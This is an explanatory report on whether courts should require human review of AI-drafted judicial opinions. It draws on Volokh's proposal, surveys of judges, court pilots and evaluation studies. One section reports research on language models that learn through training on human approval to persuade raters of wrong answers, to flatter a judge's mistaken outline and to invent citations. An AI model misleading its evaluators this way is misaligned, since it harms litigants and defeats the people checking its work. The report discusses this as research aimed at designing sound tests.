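# When should a human have to review AI-drafted judicial opinions before release?

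## What do judicial staff attorneys do, and what would it mean to release an AI's draft unreviewed?

A judicial staff attorney is a lawyer whom a court employs to research cases and draft opinions, which a judge then edits and signs. The public rarely hears of staff attorneys because the decision goes out under the judge's name. AI systems can now draft opinions too, explaining who wins a case and why, with citations to statutes and earlier decisions, and courts in several countries have started using them for this. If the drafts are good, the hours judges spend checking them may seem worth saving, but that check may be the last chance to catch a mistake before the decision binds someone.

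In this report, an AI staff attorney is any AI system that drafts judicial opinions, whether it follows a judge's instructions or proposes a result itself. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argued that courts could test such a system against human drafters and, if it did well enough, stop reviewing its work case by case. He presented the argument as a thought experiment, at a time when AI legal analysis was in its infancy. He also said that humans should keep reviewing the drafts if the AI turns out to be bad at proposing new legal rules that fit the old ones. The way courts produce opinions and the effect an opinion has once issued help explain why that weakness matters.

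### From draft to judgment

A staff attorney usually starts from an outline. In Volokh's example, the judge thinks a statute is unconstitutional because it covers more than the government's purpose requires. The judge names two cases and asks for an opinion that develops that argument. The attorney writes the opinion and the judge edits it.

Career staff attorneys are a closer model than law clerks for an AI drafter with a track record. A career staff attorney may have handled the same type of case many times, and a judge who has seen years of that attorney's work has some basis for editing lightly. Law clerks are usually recent graduates who work for a judge for a year or two. Volokh sets them aside as a comparison because their inexperience may lead judges to supervise them especially closely.

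Staff attorneys also write bench memos, which summarize a case and suggest an outcome. Judges may get these before reading the parties' briefs. Some appeals courts send simple cases to staff attorneys, who present a draft decision to a screening panel of judges. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, calls these "one-weight" cases, and they typically raise one or two issues on which the court already has directly controlling authority. Federal magistrate judges similarly write a report and recommendation for a district judge. So a good deal of judicial work already begins with an answer proposed by someone other than the deciding judge.

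The opinion explains the decision, and the judgment or order states what must be done, such as paying a sum, holding a new trial or releasing someone from custody. In a trial court, a single judge approves the text and the clerk's office enters it on the docket. In an appeals court, the draft circulates among the judges on the panel, usually three, who can join it, ask for changes or write separately. In many California trial courts, the judge posts a tentative ruling before the hearing, then adopts or changes it after the lawyers argue about it.

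Releasing an opinion or order means issuing it so that it takes legal effect. A mistake caught before release only takes time to fix. After release, someone has to notice the mistake and file a motion or an appeal, and by then a tenant may have lost an apartment or a defendant may have spent months in jail.

Releasing an AI's draft unreviewed means letting it take effect before anyone with the authority to change or reject it has examined it. The losing party could still appeal, but an appeal comes after release, and only if someone has the money and patience to bring one. A judge who signs routine orders without reading them has also released them unreviewed.

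### Precedent, and the difference between applying a rule and making one

American courts follow precedent, so a court's decision on a point of law governs later cases that raise the same point. How strongly it governs depends on which court made it. A federal trial judge in Texas must follow decisions of the Supreme Court and published decisions of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above that judge. Lawyers call these binding authority. The judge may adopt the reasoning of a Ninth Circuit decision if it is convincing, but doesn't have to, so lawyers call it persuasive authority. Another federal trial judge's ruling binds no one outside the case. Even in a binding decision, only the reasoning necessary to the result is binding, not passing remarks.

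Federal appeals courts mark most of their opinions "unpublished". Anyone can find these opinions online, and the label now means that the court does not treat them as binding in later cases. Lawyers may still cite them for whatever persuasive value they have, although California, with narrow exceptions, bars lawyers from citing unpublished state opinions. An unpublished opinion still decides the case for the parties, so a bad one mostly hurts them. A bad published opinion also controls other people's cases until a court with the power to overrule it does so.

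Most opinions apply rules that already exist. Suppose a lease requires "written notice" and the state's highest court has held that an email counts. A judge who rules for a tenant who gave notice by email is applying that rule. If another tenant sent a text message and no binding decision covers texts, the judge has to decide whether texts count, and either ruling adds a new statement of law. If an appeals court publishes that ruling, it makes law for every tenant in the state.

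The judge in the text-message case may well write as though the answer followed from the email case. In this report, therefore, a new legal rule is any statement of law in an opinion that goes beyond what earlier binding decisions settled, whether or not the author acknowledges it. Fit is how well a proposed rule agrees with existing decisions and statutes. A rule that texts count as notice would fit well if the email decision rested on email leaving a lasting record, but badly if a statute listed the acceptable electronic forms of notice and left texts out.

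The line between applying and making law is not always this clear. Some legal tests are deliberately vague, such as whether a landlord acted "reasonably". Each ruling appears to apply the test, but after enough published rulings on broken boilers, a state's landlords have something close to a specific rule about them.

### From drafting to deciding

Volokh works up to the unreviewed AI judge in steps, starting with "Judicial Staff Attorney 1.0." At this step, the judge picks the result, the AI writes the opinion, and the judge reviews and edits it. A judge who finds the draft unconvincing can ask for one that reaches the opposite result and see whether it reads better.

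In "Judicial Staff Attorney 2.0," the AI also proposes the result. In the simplest version, the AI writes a separate opinion for each possible outcome, and the judge adopts the one they find persuasive. In the more ambitious version, the AI also compares the opinions. In Volokh's notation, *R* is the set of results open in a case, *M(r)* is the most persuasive opinion the AI can write for result *r*, and *P(o)* is the persuasiveness of opinion *o* to a given audience. The AI picks a result *a* in *R* such that no other result *b* has *P(M(b))* greater than *P(M(a))*, and gives the judge *M(a)*. The judge still reviews the draft but receives only one opinion, so the case for the other side has to come from the briefs or the judge's own thinking.

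In the last step, which Volokh calls the "AI Promotion", the AI decides cases. He compares this to a law firm making an associate a partner. Partners review an associate's briefs one at a time until they conclude that the associate's judgment is good enough, and after that a single overall evaluation replaces the case-by-case checking. Volokh would want two kinds of evidence before promoting an AI staff attorney. Judges working with it should have found that they almost never need to revise its results, and its opinions should persuade a panel of evaluators at least as often as human judges' opinions do, in a blind comparison he calls the Modified John Henry Test.

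He does not think a court could do this on its own initiative. He reads Article III of the US Constitution, which sets up the federal courts, and similar state provisions as providing for human judges. AI judges would therefore need a constitutional amendment, except in some posts that legislatures created. Private AI arbitration could come sooner, because businesses can agree by contract to let an AI settle their disputes.

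In Volokh's scheme, someone always checks the drafts of an AI staff attorney. That seems right, because once review stops, whoever or whatever writes the draft is deciding the case, regardless of job title. A court that dropped review to save time would have carried out the AI Promotion, possibly without meaning to.

### Volokh's condition for review

Volokh states this condition just before the promotion argument, after listing prejudices of human judges that AI judges might help avoid. He concedes that replacing prejudice with incompetence would be foolish. If an AI staff attorney turns out to be weak at an important part of the job, such as producing new rules that are "seen by human evaluators as properly fitting the existing rules", he sees reason to require humans to check drafts involving that task, or perhaps every draft.

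In that sentence, bad fit is an example of incompetence, so other serious weaknesses could presumably trigger review too. The trigger is a finding about how the AI performs, so someone has to examine its work. The standard for fit is the opinion of evaluators, people such as retired judges who grade drafts without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote them. Volokh chose this kind of standard because he doubts that anyone can settle on a single correct answer in many legal disputes. He asks instead whether the opinion persuaded an experienced reader.

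The sentence is in a slightly odd place. It appears in the part of Volokh's article about judges who apply law or find facts, and he discusses judges who develop the law later, yet his example of a disqualifying weakness concerns new rules. The text-message case suggests the most likely explanation, which is that new rules come up in ordinary disputes, so a court cannot keep an AI away from them just by assigning it easy cases.

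Volokh's condition offers two remedies, both forms of mandatory human review, in which a person with authority to change or reject a draft must examine it before release. Blanket review covers every draft. Partial review covers only drafts that meet a stated criterion, which in Volokh's version is that the draft proposes a new rule. He does not explain what should move a court from partial to blanket review. A court might make that change because it cannot reliably tell which drafts contain new rules, or because problems with new rules may be a sign of problems elsewhere.

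Courts could also use an audit, which Volokh's sentence does not mention. An audit checks a random sample of opinions, usually after release, to estimate how often they are wrong. Suppose a court's AI drafts 1,000 opinions a month. Under blanket review, people read all 1,000 before release. Under partial review, they might read the 60 that propose new rules and release the other 940 unread. Under an audit, the court releases everything and then has someone read 50 opinions picked at random. If 5 of those 50 contain a serious error, meaning a mistake that changes the result, misstates binding law, or relies on an authority or fact that does not exist, the court can estimate that roughly 100 of the month's opinions have one. An audit is therefore a good way to find out whether review is needed, but it would leave about 95 of those opinions unidentified, which makes it a poor substitute for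 review where a single mistake does lasting harm.

### How far AI drafting has gone

Drafting with AI still looked rare among American federal judges at the end of 2025. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed that December to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges then serving on the bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals benches. The sample was stratified to represent each type of judge in proportion, and 112 judges answered. Of these, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the main use, at 30%.

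Few judges had used AI for drafting. Of the 110 who answered the question about uses, two (1.8%) had used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three (2.7%) had used it to edit them. Another eight (7.3%) had used it to draft letters, articles and other unfiled documents. About a third of judges permitted AI in their chambers, and several of those commented that it must not write opinions or orders.

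Fewer than a quarter of the judges replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely to do so. The 61.6% includes some very light use, since fifteen respondents reported using a listed tool but said two questions later that they did not use AI in their work. The drafting figure could be too low, because judges were describing their own habits and some admitted they did not know what their staff did. The biggest gap for this report is that only six appeals judges answered, since published appellate opinions are the ones whose new rules bind other courts.

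*Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes judges who speak openly about drafting with AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, says he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case, in areas of law he knows particularly well. This is almost exactly Judicial Staff Attorney 1.0, with a reviewer well placed to spot mistakes. Christopher Patterson, the chief judge of a Florida trial court, says it is quicker to add facts and case law to an AI draft than to start from scratch. Wu found no court or vendor proposing that AI take over the judge's role, but two federal judges had to correct rulings in 2025 after members of their staff used AI.

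In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a one-year pilot of an "AI clerk" that the start-up Learned Hand builds from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Six judges and their research attorneys use it to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. The pilot covers certain civil motions, but the contract, worth about $314,000, also sets out how testing could expand to criminal, family and probate cases. It allows the tool to be used on motions to suppress evidence and on prisoners' challenges to their convictions.

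A court spokesperson told reporters that the tool is being tested on motions judges have already decided, not on live cases, and that implementation is months or years away. But the contract permits testing on live cases, and the court would not tell reporters whether litigants know about the tests. The court's AI policy requires disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so a judge who lightly edits an AI draft can release it without disclosing the use of AI. The court is judging the tool by the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, the comparison Volokh had in mind. As of LAist's report, Learned Hand had not published the results of its own accuracy and bias tests. The company told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its product.

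Brazil has built drafting tools into its courts on a much larger scale, and the workload explains a good deal of it. The country had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, describe four systems that Brazilian courts have introduced:

| System | Court | What it produces |
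|---|---|---|
| ASSIS | Rio de Janeiro State Court | Draft decisions and summaries, from the case file and existing case law |
| Chat-JT | Labor courts | Help with rulings in line with prevailing precedent |
| Logos | Superior Court of Justice | Draft rulings and case assessments, especially in repetitive matters |
| MARIA | Supreme Court | Draft summaries and headnotes for opinions, which the justices edit |

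Brazil already requires blanket review. Under a resolution issued in March 2025 by the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, a human must review any AI-generated text before it goes into a decision or a draft opinion. The resolution also forbids judges to ask a generative AI what they should decide, which on paper rules out anything like Judicial Staff Attorney 2.0. Ferrari, a federal judge, sat on the group that drafted the resolution.

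Outsiders have trouble telling how well judges follow such rules. Motta (2026) reported the council's newest figures on 2 December 2026 in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. Judges' use of AI had surged, but only 5.5% of judges systematically disclosed it. A litigant reading a Brazilian judgment will usually not know whether there was an AI draft to review.

China's courts have had drafting software for longer. A national program for finding similar past cases, begun in 2015, includes a component that generates draft judgments. In Hangzhou, a system called Xiao Zhi 3.0, in use since 2019, analyzes filings, weighs evidence and drafts judicial documents. It helped resolve one much-publicized dispute in under 30 minutes from start to finish. Ferrari and colleagues, who relied on published documents and secondary literature for China, could not establish how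 many decisions there involve AI.

Some of the Chinese systems also check judges' decisions against the AI's recommendations. FaXin, a national legal model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, sends an alert for supervisory review whenever a judge departs from its recommendation, and the record counts toward the judge's performance review. Judges can still reject the recommendation, but they have a career reason to follow it.

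## How would a court test whether an AI's drafts are good enough?

Volokh's condition depends on a finding that the AI is bad at some part of opinion writing, so a court needs a way to test this. Judges learn little from reading a few drafts and liking them, because they have nothing to compare the drafts with. Volokh's Modified John Henry Test compares the AI's work with that of the people it would replace. He named it after the railroad worker of American legend who raced a steam drill.

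### How the Modified John Henry Test works

In the general version, a program competes with about ten average performers in some field on the same ten or so tasks. If the field has no objective scores, about ten experts grade the work without knowing which contestant is the computer. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant.

Volokh describes a detailed test for legal briefs. A client hires ten lawyers to write ten briefs each, has the software write briefs on the same issues, and asks ten retired judges which ones persuade them most. If all the lawyers write on the same ten issues, there are 100 human briefs and 10 from the software, or 1,100 readings if every judge reads every brief. He concedes that this is expensive, but the software's developer could pay for it once on behalf of many clients. An impartial organization would run the test and pay the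 retired judges a flat fee in advance, presumably so that their income doesn't depend on the result.

A court could do much the same with opinions. It might take fifty closed appeals, give the same briefs and record to its staff attorneys and to the AI, and put all the drafts into one format with no names. The cases have to be the same for everyone, or the AI could look good because it got the easy ones. The court should also ask the evaluators to guess which drafts came from the AI, because the test isn't really blind if they usually guess right.

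The court also needs a decision rule before it sees any results. Volokh would accept a majority, a supermajority or some other rule, depending on how cautious the court wants to be. If six of ten evaluators think the AI did at least as well as the average attorney, it passes under a simple-majority rule but fails under a two-thirds rule.

Law already has something close to a John Henry Test, though for teaching rather than judging. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions typical of contracts courses, answered them, and then judged 2,918 anonymized comparisons between human and AI answers. The professors preferred the AI answers 75.33% of the time, and the AI models did about as well as the best instructor. The professors also flagged fewer of the AI answers as harmful (3.53%, against 12.06% of the human ones). A short answer for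 a student is much simpler to evaluate than an opinion based on a long trial record, so the result doesn't carry over directly to courts. But it shows that the method is practical, and that legal experts may well prefer AI text when they don't know which text is AI-written.

Other tests have been much weaker. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes how the developers of Arbitrus.ai, an AI arbitrator, tested it. An AI wrote the briefs for 100 invented disputes, Arbitrus decided them, and people checked that the authorities it cited existed, were relevant to the issues and resolved the dispute. This check can catch made-up citations, but it can't show whether Arbitrus decides disputes as well as a person would, because no human arbitrator decided the same disputes and no lawyer wrote the briefs.

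### Which humans the AI has to match

Under what Volokh calls the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion," an AI passes if it does as well as the average person it would replace. Suppose ten staff attorneys write opinions in the same 100 cases, and the panel agrees with an average of 74 drafts per attorney, with a range of 58 to 86. An AI that persuades the panel in 75 cases passes, even if four of the attorneys did better. A court can't fill all ten jobs with its best attorney, so the average fairly describes what it would get without the AI.

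The average has to come from the right group, though. An AI candidate for the Supreme Court would have to match the experienced appellate judges whom presidents usually consider, not the typical candidate for a state trial court. Similarly, when an AI staff attorney's drafts go to a judge, they should be compared with the drafts that human staff attorneys send to judges. Once the court stops reviewing, the AI's draft replaces the finished opinion, which today is an attorney's draft with the judge's corrections. An AI could match the attorneys and still fall short of that. Volokh allows for this, since he would have an AI judge compete with human judges, but a court in a hurry could easily stop reviewing once the AI's drafts were as good as the attorneys'.

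An average can also hide the worst mistakes. Volokh gives the example of two court interpreters who each get 10% of sentences wrong. If one of them turns "I didn't do it" into "I did it", that interpreter is far more dangerous, so Volokh suggests weighting mistakes by how serious they are. For opinions, that means counting serious errors separately from the panel's overall verdict. Otherwise, an AI that writes slightly better than the average attorney in 98 of 100 cases and invents a controlling precedent in the other two might still be rated better overall.

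### Measuring what human editing adds

The version of the test most relevant to human review comes from Volokh's discussion of briefs. A client who doesn't trust the software can have an experienced lawyer edit its drafts. To find out whether the editing is worth paying for, the client submits the edited and unedited briefs to a panel of judges who don't know which is which. If the panel finds no measurable difference in persuasiveness, the editing may no longer be worth the cost.

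This comparison would also work well for opinions, though he doesn't extend it to them. A court could take 100 AI drafts and keep a copy of each. Judges would review and edit the originals as they normally do, and evaluators would then read both sets, with nobody reading two versions of the same opinion. If the evaluators agree with 78 of the unedited drafts and 84 of the edited ones, review has added six percentage points. If the figures are 78 and 79, review has added almost nothing by this measure, and it could even make the drafts worse.

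An independent panel's grades are better evidence than the revision rate, which Volokh also relies on when he imagines judges who almost never need to revise the AI's results. A judge may leave a draft unchanged because it is right or because the judge is rushing to finish, and the revision rate is the same either way. The panel can tell these cases apart because it also grades the drafts the judge left unchanged.

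If the comparison shows no difference, the test may have been too small to detect one. The editing judges should spend about as long on each draft as they would in ordinary work, since a judge who knows that researchers are watching may read more closely. The choice of outcome to measure matters most. Suppose a judge replaces a citation to a nonexistent case with a real one. That edit removes a serious error, but evaluators who don't look up citations may find the two versions equally persuasive. A court that measured only persuasion would then conclude that the edit was worthless.

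### Volokh's case for persuasion

Volokh points out that judges already write to persuade. They want the losing party to accept that the court took its arguments seriously, colleagues on the panel to join their opinions, and higher courts to affirm. Trial judges in Pennsylvania do this openly. After an appeal, they write opinions addressed to the appellate court, which often end by saying that their order "should be affirmed".

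His main argument rests on doubt that anyone can settle on one correct answer in many disputes. Even a single lawyer may find several answers defensible, especially when the legal test is whether something was "reasonable". But each evaluator can still say whether an opinion persuaded them to agree with its result. They can do this for discretionary decisions too, such as the length of a sentence. An evaluator who cares about compassion can also consider whether the opinion persuaded them that its result was compassionate.

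Volokh counts an opinion as persuasive only if the evaluators agree with it, though it may simply confirm what they already thought. Lawyers often call an argument persuasive when it hasn't persuaded them. Under Volokh's test, a panel that gives a draft nine out of ten for craft must still say whether it would decide the case that way.

Judicial Staff Attorney 2.0 uses the same standard. For each possible result *a* in *R*, the AI writes the best opinion it can, *M*(*a*). It then proposes the result whose opinion is most persuasive, meaning the one with the highest *P*(*M*(*a*)). In the text-message dispute, the two results in *R* are that a text counts as written notice and that it doesn't. *P* could be the share of a panel that would agree with an opinion. If 70% of the panel would agree with the best opinion for the tenant and 40% with the best one for the landlord, the AI proposes a ruling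 for the tenant.

The two percentages don't have to add up to 100. Suppose 70% of the panel would agree with the opinion for the tenant if they read it alone, and 60% would agree with the one for the landlord. The AI would still propose a ruling for the tenant, but at least 30% of the panel would agree with whichever opinion they read. For those evaluators, agreement reflects the writing more than the law. A court could check for this by having the AI write both opinions in each test case and giving each one to a random half of the panel. If large majorities of both halves agree with what they read, the court shouldn't treat persuasion as a good guide to the result.

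For questions of fact, Volokh would score an AI fact-finder on whether it finds the truth rather than on how persuasive it is. He would test it on recorded testimony from cases where the organizers know what happened, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later. So his preference for persuasion depends on there being no known answer to check against. But some legal questions have answers a librarian could check, such as whether a case exists, whether a quotation is accurate and whether the legislature has repealed a statute.

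### Can a drafter learn to persuade people of wrong answers?

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model to get higher predicted ratings. This teaches the model to produce answers people approve of, which are usually better answers. But where people can't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one that looks right, training may reward both. Training an AI staff attorney on what judges accept could likewise reward wrong drafts that look right, and so could a developer's efforts to pass a persuasion test.

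Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote computer programs. The researchers knew the correct answers. They recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters earned more for correct judgments.

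After RLHF, the raters approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the models' output, depending on the setup, but the models were hardly more accurate. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Although nobody had set out to make the models misleading, they had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. Some of their programs passed the simple tests that raters tended to write but failed on harder inputs.

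These numbers now look doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs might explain much of the result, because they made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, which is a good reason to design a test carefully. But the 2024 percentages are not a reliable basis for estimating how often an AI drafter would fool a panel.

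A court could have someone outside the evaluation panel verify every citation and quotation before the panel sees the drafts, and count failures as serious errors however persuasive the opinion is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that merely looks sourced, and that developers skip this expensive step when they collect people's preferences. Evaluators who read the drafts without looking anything up would be skipping it too.

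A drafter may also learn to tell judges what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. This is especially worrying for Judicial Staff Attorney 1.0, which starts from a judge's outline. If the outline misreads a precedent, a good human attorney would say so, but a sycophantic AI would write a polished opinion around the mistake. A test that used only sound outlines would miss this problem, so some of the outlines should contain planted mistakes.

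Under the heading "Persuasion Anxiety", Volokh addresses the worry that an AI's drafts could persuade evaluators without being sound. His evaluators would be retired judges with decades of practice at resisting skilled persuaders, and he expects them to be good at recognizing arguments that make legal sense and ignoring improper appeals to emotion. If a draft persuades such a panel, the panel has accepted its reasoning, and he asks what more anyone could reasonably want. He admits that the evaluators will have biases and fall for some fallacies, but says the same is true of the people who choose human judges.

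This is a reasonable answer to emotional manipulation but a less convincing one to omissions. A retired judge can't tell from experience alone that a draft has left out a controlling case from last spring, or that page 412 of the record contradicts its account of the facts. In ordinary litigation, the other side's lawyer points such things out. The evaluators should therefore have both sides' briefs, the record, and enough time to use them, which makes the test slower and more expensive. None of these experiments tested retired judges. The raters whom Wen and colleagues recruited for the reading task had three minutes and no legal training, so we can't infer much from their mistakes about how a careful judicial panel would do.

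### Good reasoning and matching the court

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) compared the quality of an AI's legal reasoning with whether it reached the same result as the European Court of Human Rights. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases about freedom of expression and asked it to analyze each one and predict whether the court had found a violation. The court decides these cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

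The researchers collected 30 cases and tried three prompts. One gave only minor guidance, another gave an expert's description of the four steps, and a third had the model work out the steps from the court's official guide. For 22 of the cases, three senior law students then rated how comprehensively the AI had handled each step, on a scale of 1 to 5. They had the court's own reasoning in front of them as they scored.

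The expert's instructions raised the average score from 3.95 to 4.45 but didn't improve the predictions, which were right 82% of the time with minimal guidance and 77% with the expert's instructions. Always answering "violation" would also have been right in 77% of the cases. Across the 60 analyses the students rated, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Analyses that reached the court's result scored 4.27 on average, and those that didn't scored 4.20.

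One of the cases, *Tergek v Türkiye*, concerned a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted the restriction partly because staff couldn't reasonably check large amounts of loose paper for hidden messages, a practical point the AI missed. But the court also treated the restriction as lawful because the parties hadn't disputed that, and the AI couldn't take this into account because its input left out the parties' arguments. Some of its wrong predictions may therefore reflect missing information rather than poor reasoning.

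There are other reasons to be cautious about the 0.08 correlation. The sample is small, it covers one model and one article of the Convention, and most of the ratings were 4s and 5s, which leaves little room for a correlation to appear. The students also rated how comprehensive the analyses were, without saying whether they agreed with them, so the study does not directly test Volokh's persuasion criterion. But it illustrates his warning about praise well. A court that asked its evaluators for marks out of five could end up giving high marks to opinions that reach the wrong result.

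### Using AI systems as graders

One modest test of briefs takes 1,100 readings, so courts will be tempted to let AI systems do the grading. Judicial Staff Attorney 2.0 already needs an AI grader, because it has to estimate *P* to choose between results. Volokh imagines an algorithm that scores each opinion on a "likely persuasion meter". If the meter gives high scores to the wrong sort of argument, the AI will consistently propose the wrong results.

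Raina and colleagues had three AI models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, grade the same material the law students had graded. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the AI graders but only 0.09 among the students. Each AI grader's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33. The AI graders seem to have shared a standard that differed from the students'.

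The students' chance-corrected agreement of 0.09 understates how consistently they graded. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Because nearly all the scores were high, chance would have produced a lot of agreement, which the statistic discounts. Small differences among high scores are also hard for any grader to predict, so the weak correlations may partly reflect noise in the students' ratings. The AI graders matched the students 96% to 98% of the time on the simpler question of whether the analysis included a given step.

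Results from outside law are mixed. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), an AI grader's scores for real debates predicted well which replies had changed someone's view, which is encouraging for the persuasion meter. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) compared AI graders with 25 human evaluators, all AI researchers, and found that the humans preferred text with emotional resonance while the AI graders preferred structured logic. A preference for structured logic may suit a court, but a grader with that preference could still give a high score to a long, orderly and mistaken opinion. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), AI models were more likely to give up their own answers when a rebuttal contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct, though they held on to correct answers better than to incorrect ones.

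Better instructions may help AI graders. Raina and colleagues cite a benchmark based on the Greek bar exam, on which AI graders agreed with human experts only when the graders had detailed marking guides tied to passages in expert answers. A court could write such guides for old cases with known issues. For now, it makes sense to use AI graders to check that a draft addresses every claim and to flag suspicious citations, and to leave the question of agreement to people. If a court uses AI graders for more than that, they should come from developers other than the drafter's, because a model may score text that resembles its own too highly.

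### "Good enough" compared with what?

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that AI legal work shouldn't be called "good enough" just because it reads well. They say that validating an AI's answers requires an external benchmark, an accepted standard that doesn't depend on the AI or on the tester's reaction to it. Without one, people tend to trust the AI when it tells them what they already believe.

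Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude the briefs in Supreme Court cases and asked it to decide them. Of the 37 cases the Court had decided so far that term, Claude reached the same result in 27, or 73%. Unikowsky didn't treat the other ten as mistakes, and wrote that he was often more persuaded by Claude's analysis than by the Court's. That may be a fair assessment, but it makes his own judgment the benchmark instead of the Court's decisions, and other people have no particular reason to accept that benchmark.

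A Modified John Henry Test would fix some weaknesses of Unikowsky's evaluation, which he did alone, knowing which analysis was Claude's. The test would use ten retired judges who don't know who wrote each opinion, so it would be harder to attribute their verdict to enthusiasm for AI. But the panel's agreement would still be the only benchmark, and Grimmelman and colleagues doubt that agreement is as informative as it used to be. A well-argued opinion was once decent evidence that its author had worked through the law, because it was hard to write one otherwise. A language model can produce one for either side on request. Teachers have the same problem with essays, and at least two of the paper's three authors have stopped giving take-home exams.

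Volokh would reply that only the soundness of the opinion matters, not how the AI produced it. That answers objections to the AI's process, but not the doubt about whether evaluators can recognize a sound opinion by reading it. They probably can for many drafts. For the rest, the court needs evidence independent of the evaluators' reactions.

The critics also found that small changes in a question's wording can change an AI's answer. In an insurance case, a federal judge had asked chatbots whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping". Grimmelman and colleagues put the judge's questions to an older OpenAI model 1,000 times, and it said yes twice as often as no. When they phrased the opening question more casually ("whats landscaping mean?"), it said no six times as often as yes. Current models may be more consistent, which a court can check by running each test case several times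 with trivial changes to the instructions and counting how often the result changes.

The test should have an answer key wherever the law provides a clear answer. It should include some cases that binding authority clearly settles and some that contain traps, such as a repealed statute in one party's brief or a misquoted precedent. A draft that falls into a trap has a serious error, whether or not the panel liked it. The panel's agreement would then decide only the open questions, where Volokh's argument for persuasion is strongest.

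New legal rules are among those open questions, and they are even harder for the panel to judge. Whether a new rule is good often depends on its consequences, such as how people will respond to it and whether later courts will find it workable. Volokh admits that evaluators are not very good at predicting such things, so an AI might win because its predictions appeal to people who are themselves mistaken. He would still use the test as the best measure available, but it would give a court its weakest evidence about the drafts that his condition singles out for review.

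## How can evaluators tell whether a proposed new rule fits existing precedent?

Volokh would have humans review an AI's drafts if evaluators don't think its new rules fit the existing ones, but he doesn't define fit. One evaluator might ask only whether a new rule contradicts an earlier decision. Another might also ask whether it makes sense alongside the earlier decisions, and so reject a rule that the first would accept. To get usable grades, a court has to define fit before the test. Its evaluators also have to find the new rules in a draft, which can be harder than grading them.

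### What a court can do with a precedent

Suppose a notice of appeal reached a state court four days late. The post office confirmed a backlog that week, but the litigant had no receipt showing the mailing date. The state's highest court excused the lateness because of the mail delay. The part of the decision that binds later courts, which American lawyers call the holding, is roughly that a mail delay excuses a late appeal.

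A lower court can follow this precedent by excusing the next litigant who has a mail delay and no receipt. It must do so even if its judges think the highest court was wrong.

The lower court can instead distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in some relevant way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the new ruling must be narrower than the earlier one and still support the earlier result. A court couldn't distinguish the mail case with a rule under which the first litigant would have lost.

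A court extends a precedent when it applies the precedent's reasoning to a situation the holding doesn't cover, which lawyers call reasoning by analogy. Suppose a precedent excused a litigant whose appeal was late because the mail was delayed, and in a new case a litigant misses the deadline because the court's filing website crashed on the last day. The holding about mail doesn't require the judge to excuse the second litigant, but the judge may do so because both litigants lost time when a service they depended on failed.

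Overruling ends a precedent's binding force, and only some courts may do it. A lower court can distinguish a decision of the highest court but can't overrule it.

Courts create new legal rules when they distinguish, extend or overrule precedent. A lower court cannot overrule a higher court's precedent, but an AI drafting for it can still lawfully propose a new rule by distinguishing or extending that precedent, even in an ordinary case.

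Whether a new rule fits a precedent depends largely on how broadly the drafter describes the precedent. The encyclopedia uses the case of a person who became ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle containing a decomposing snail. The manufacturer was liable, but the precedent's reach depends on whether a lawyer describes the product as a beverage, something people consume, or any article for human use. The mail case could similarly be about the post, delivery services, or anything outside a litigant's control. The court's reasoning usually supports one level of generality, but sometimes it leaves the question open.

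### New rules that a draft doesn't announce

Judges rarely state their holdings in a fixed form, and even when they do, the exact words don't bind later courts. Whoever drafts the next opinion has to paraphrase the holding, and a paraphrase can change the law. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that the reasons a judge gives become information for later decision-makers who use the case as precedent. Those decision-makers may therefore adopt the change too.

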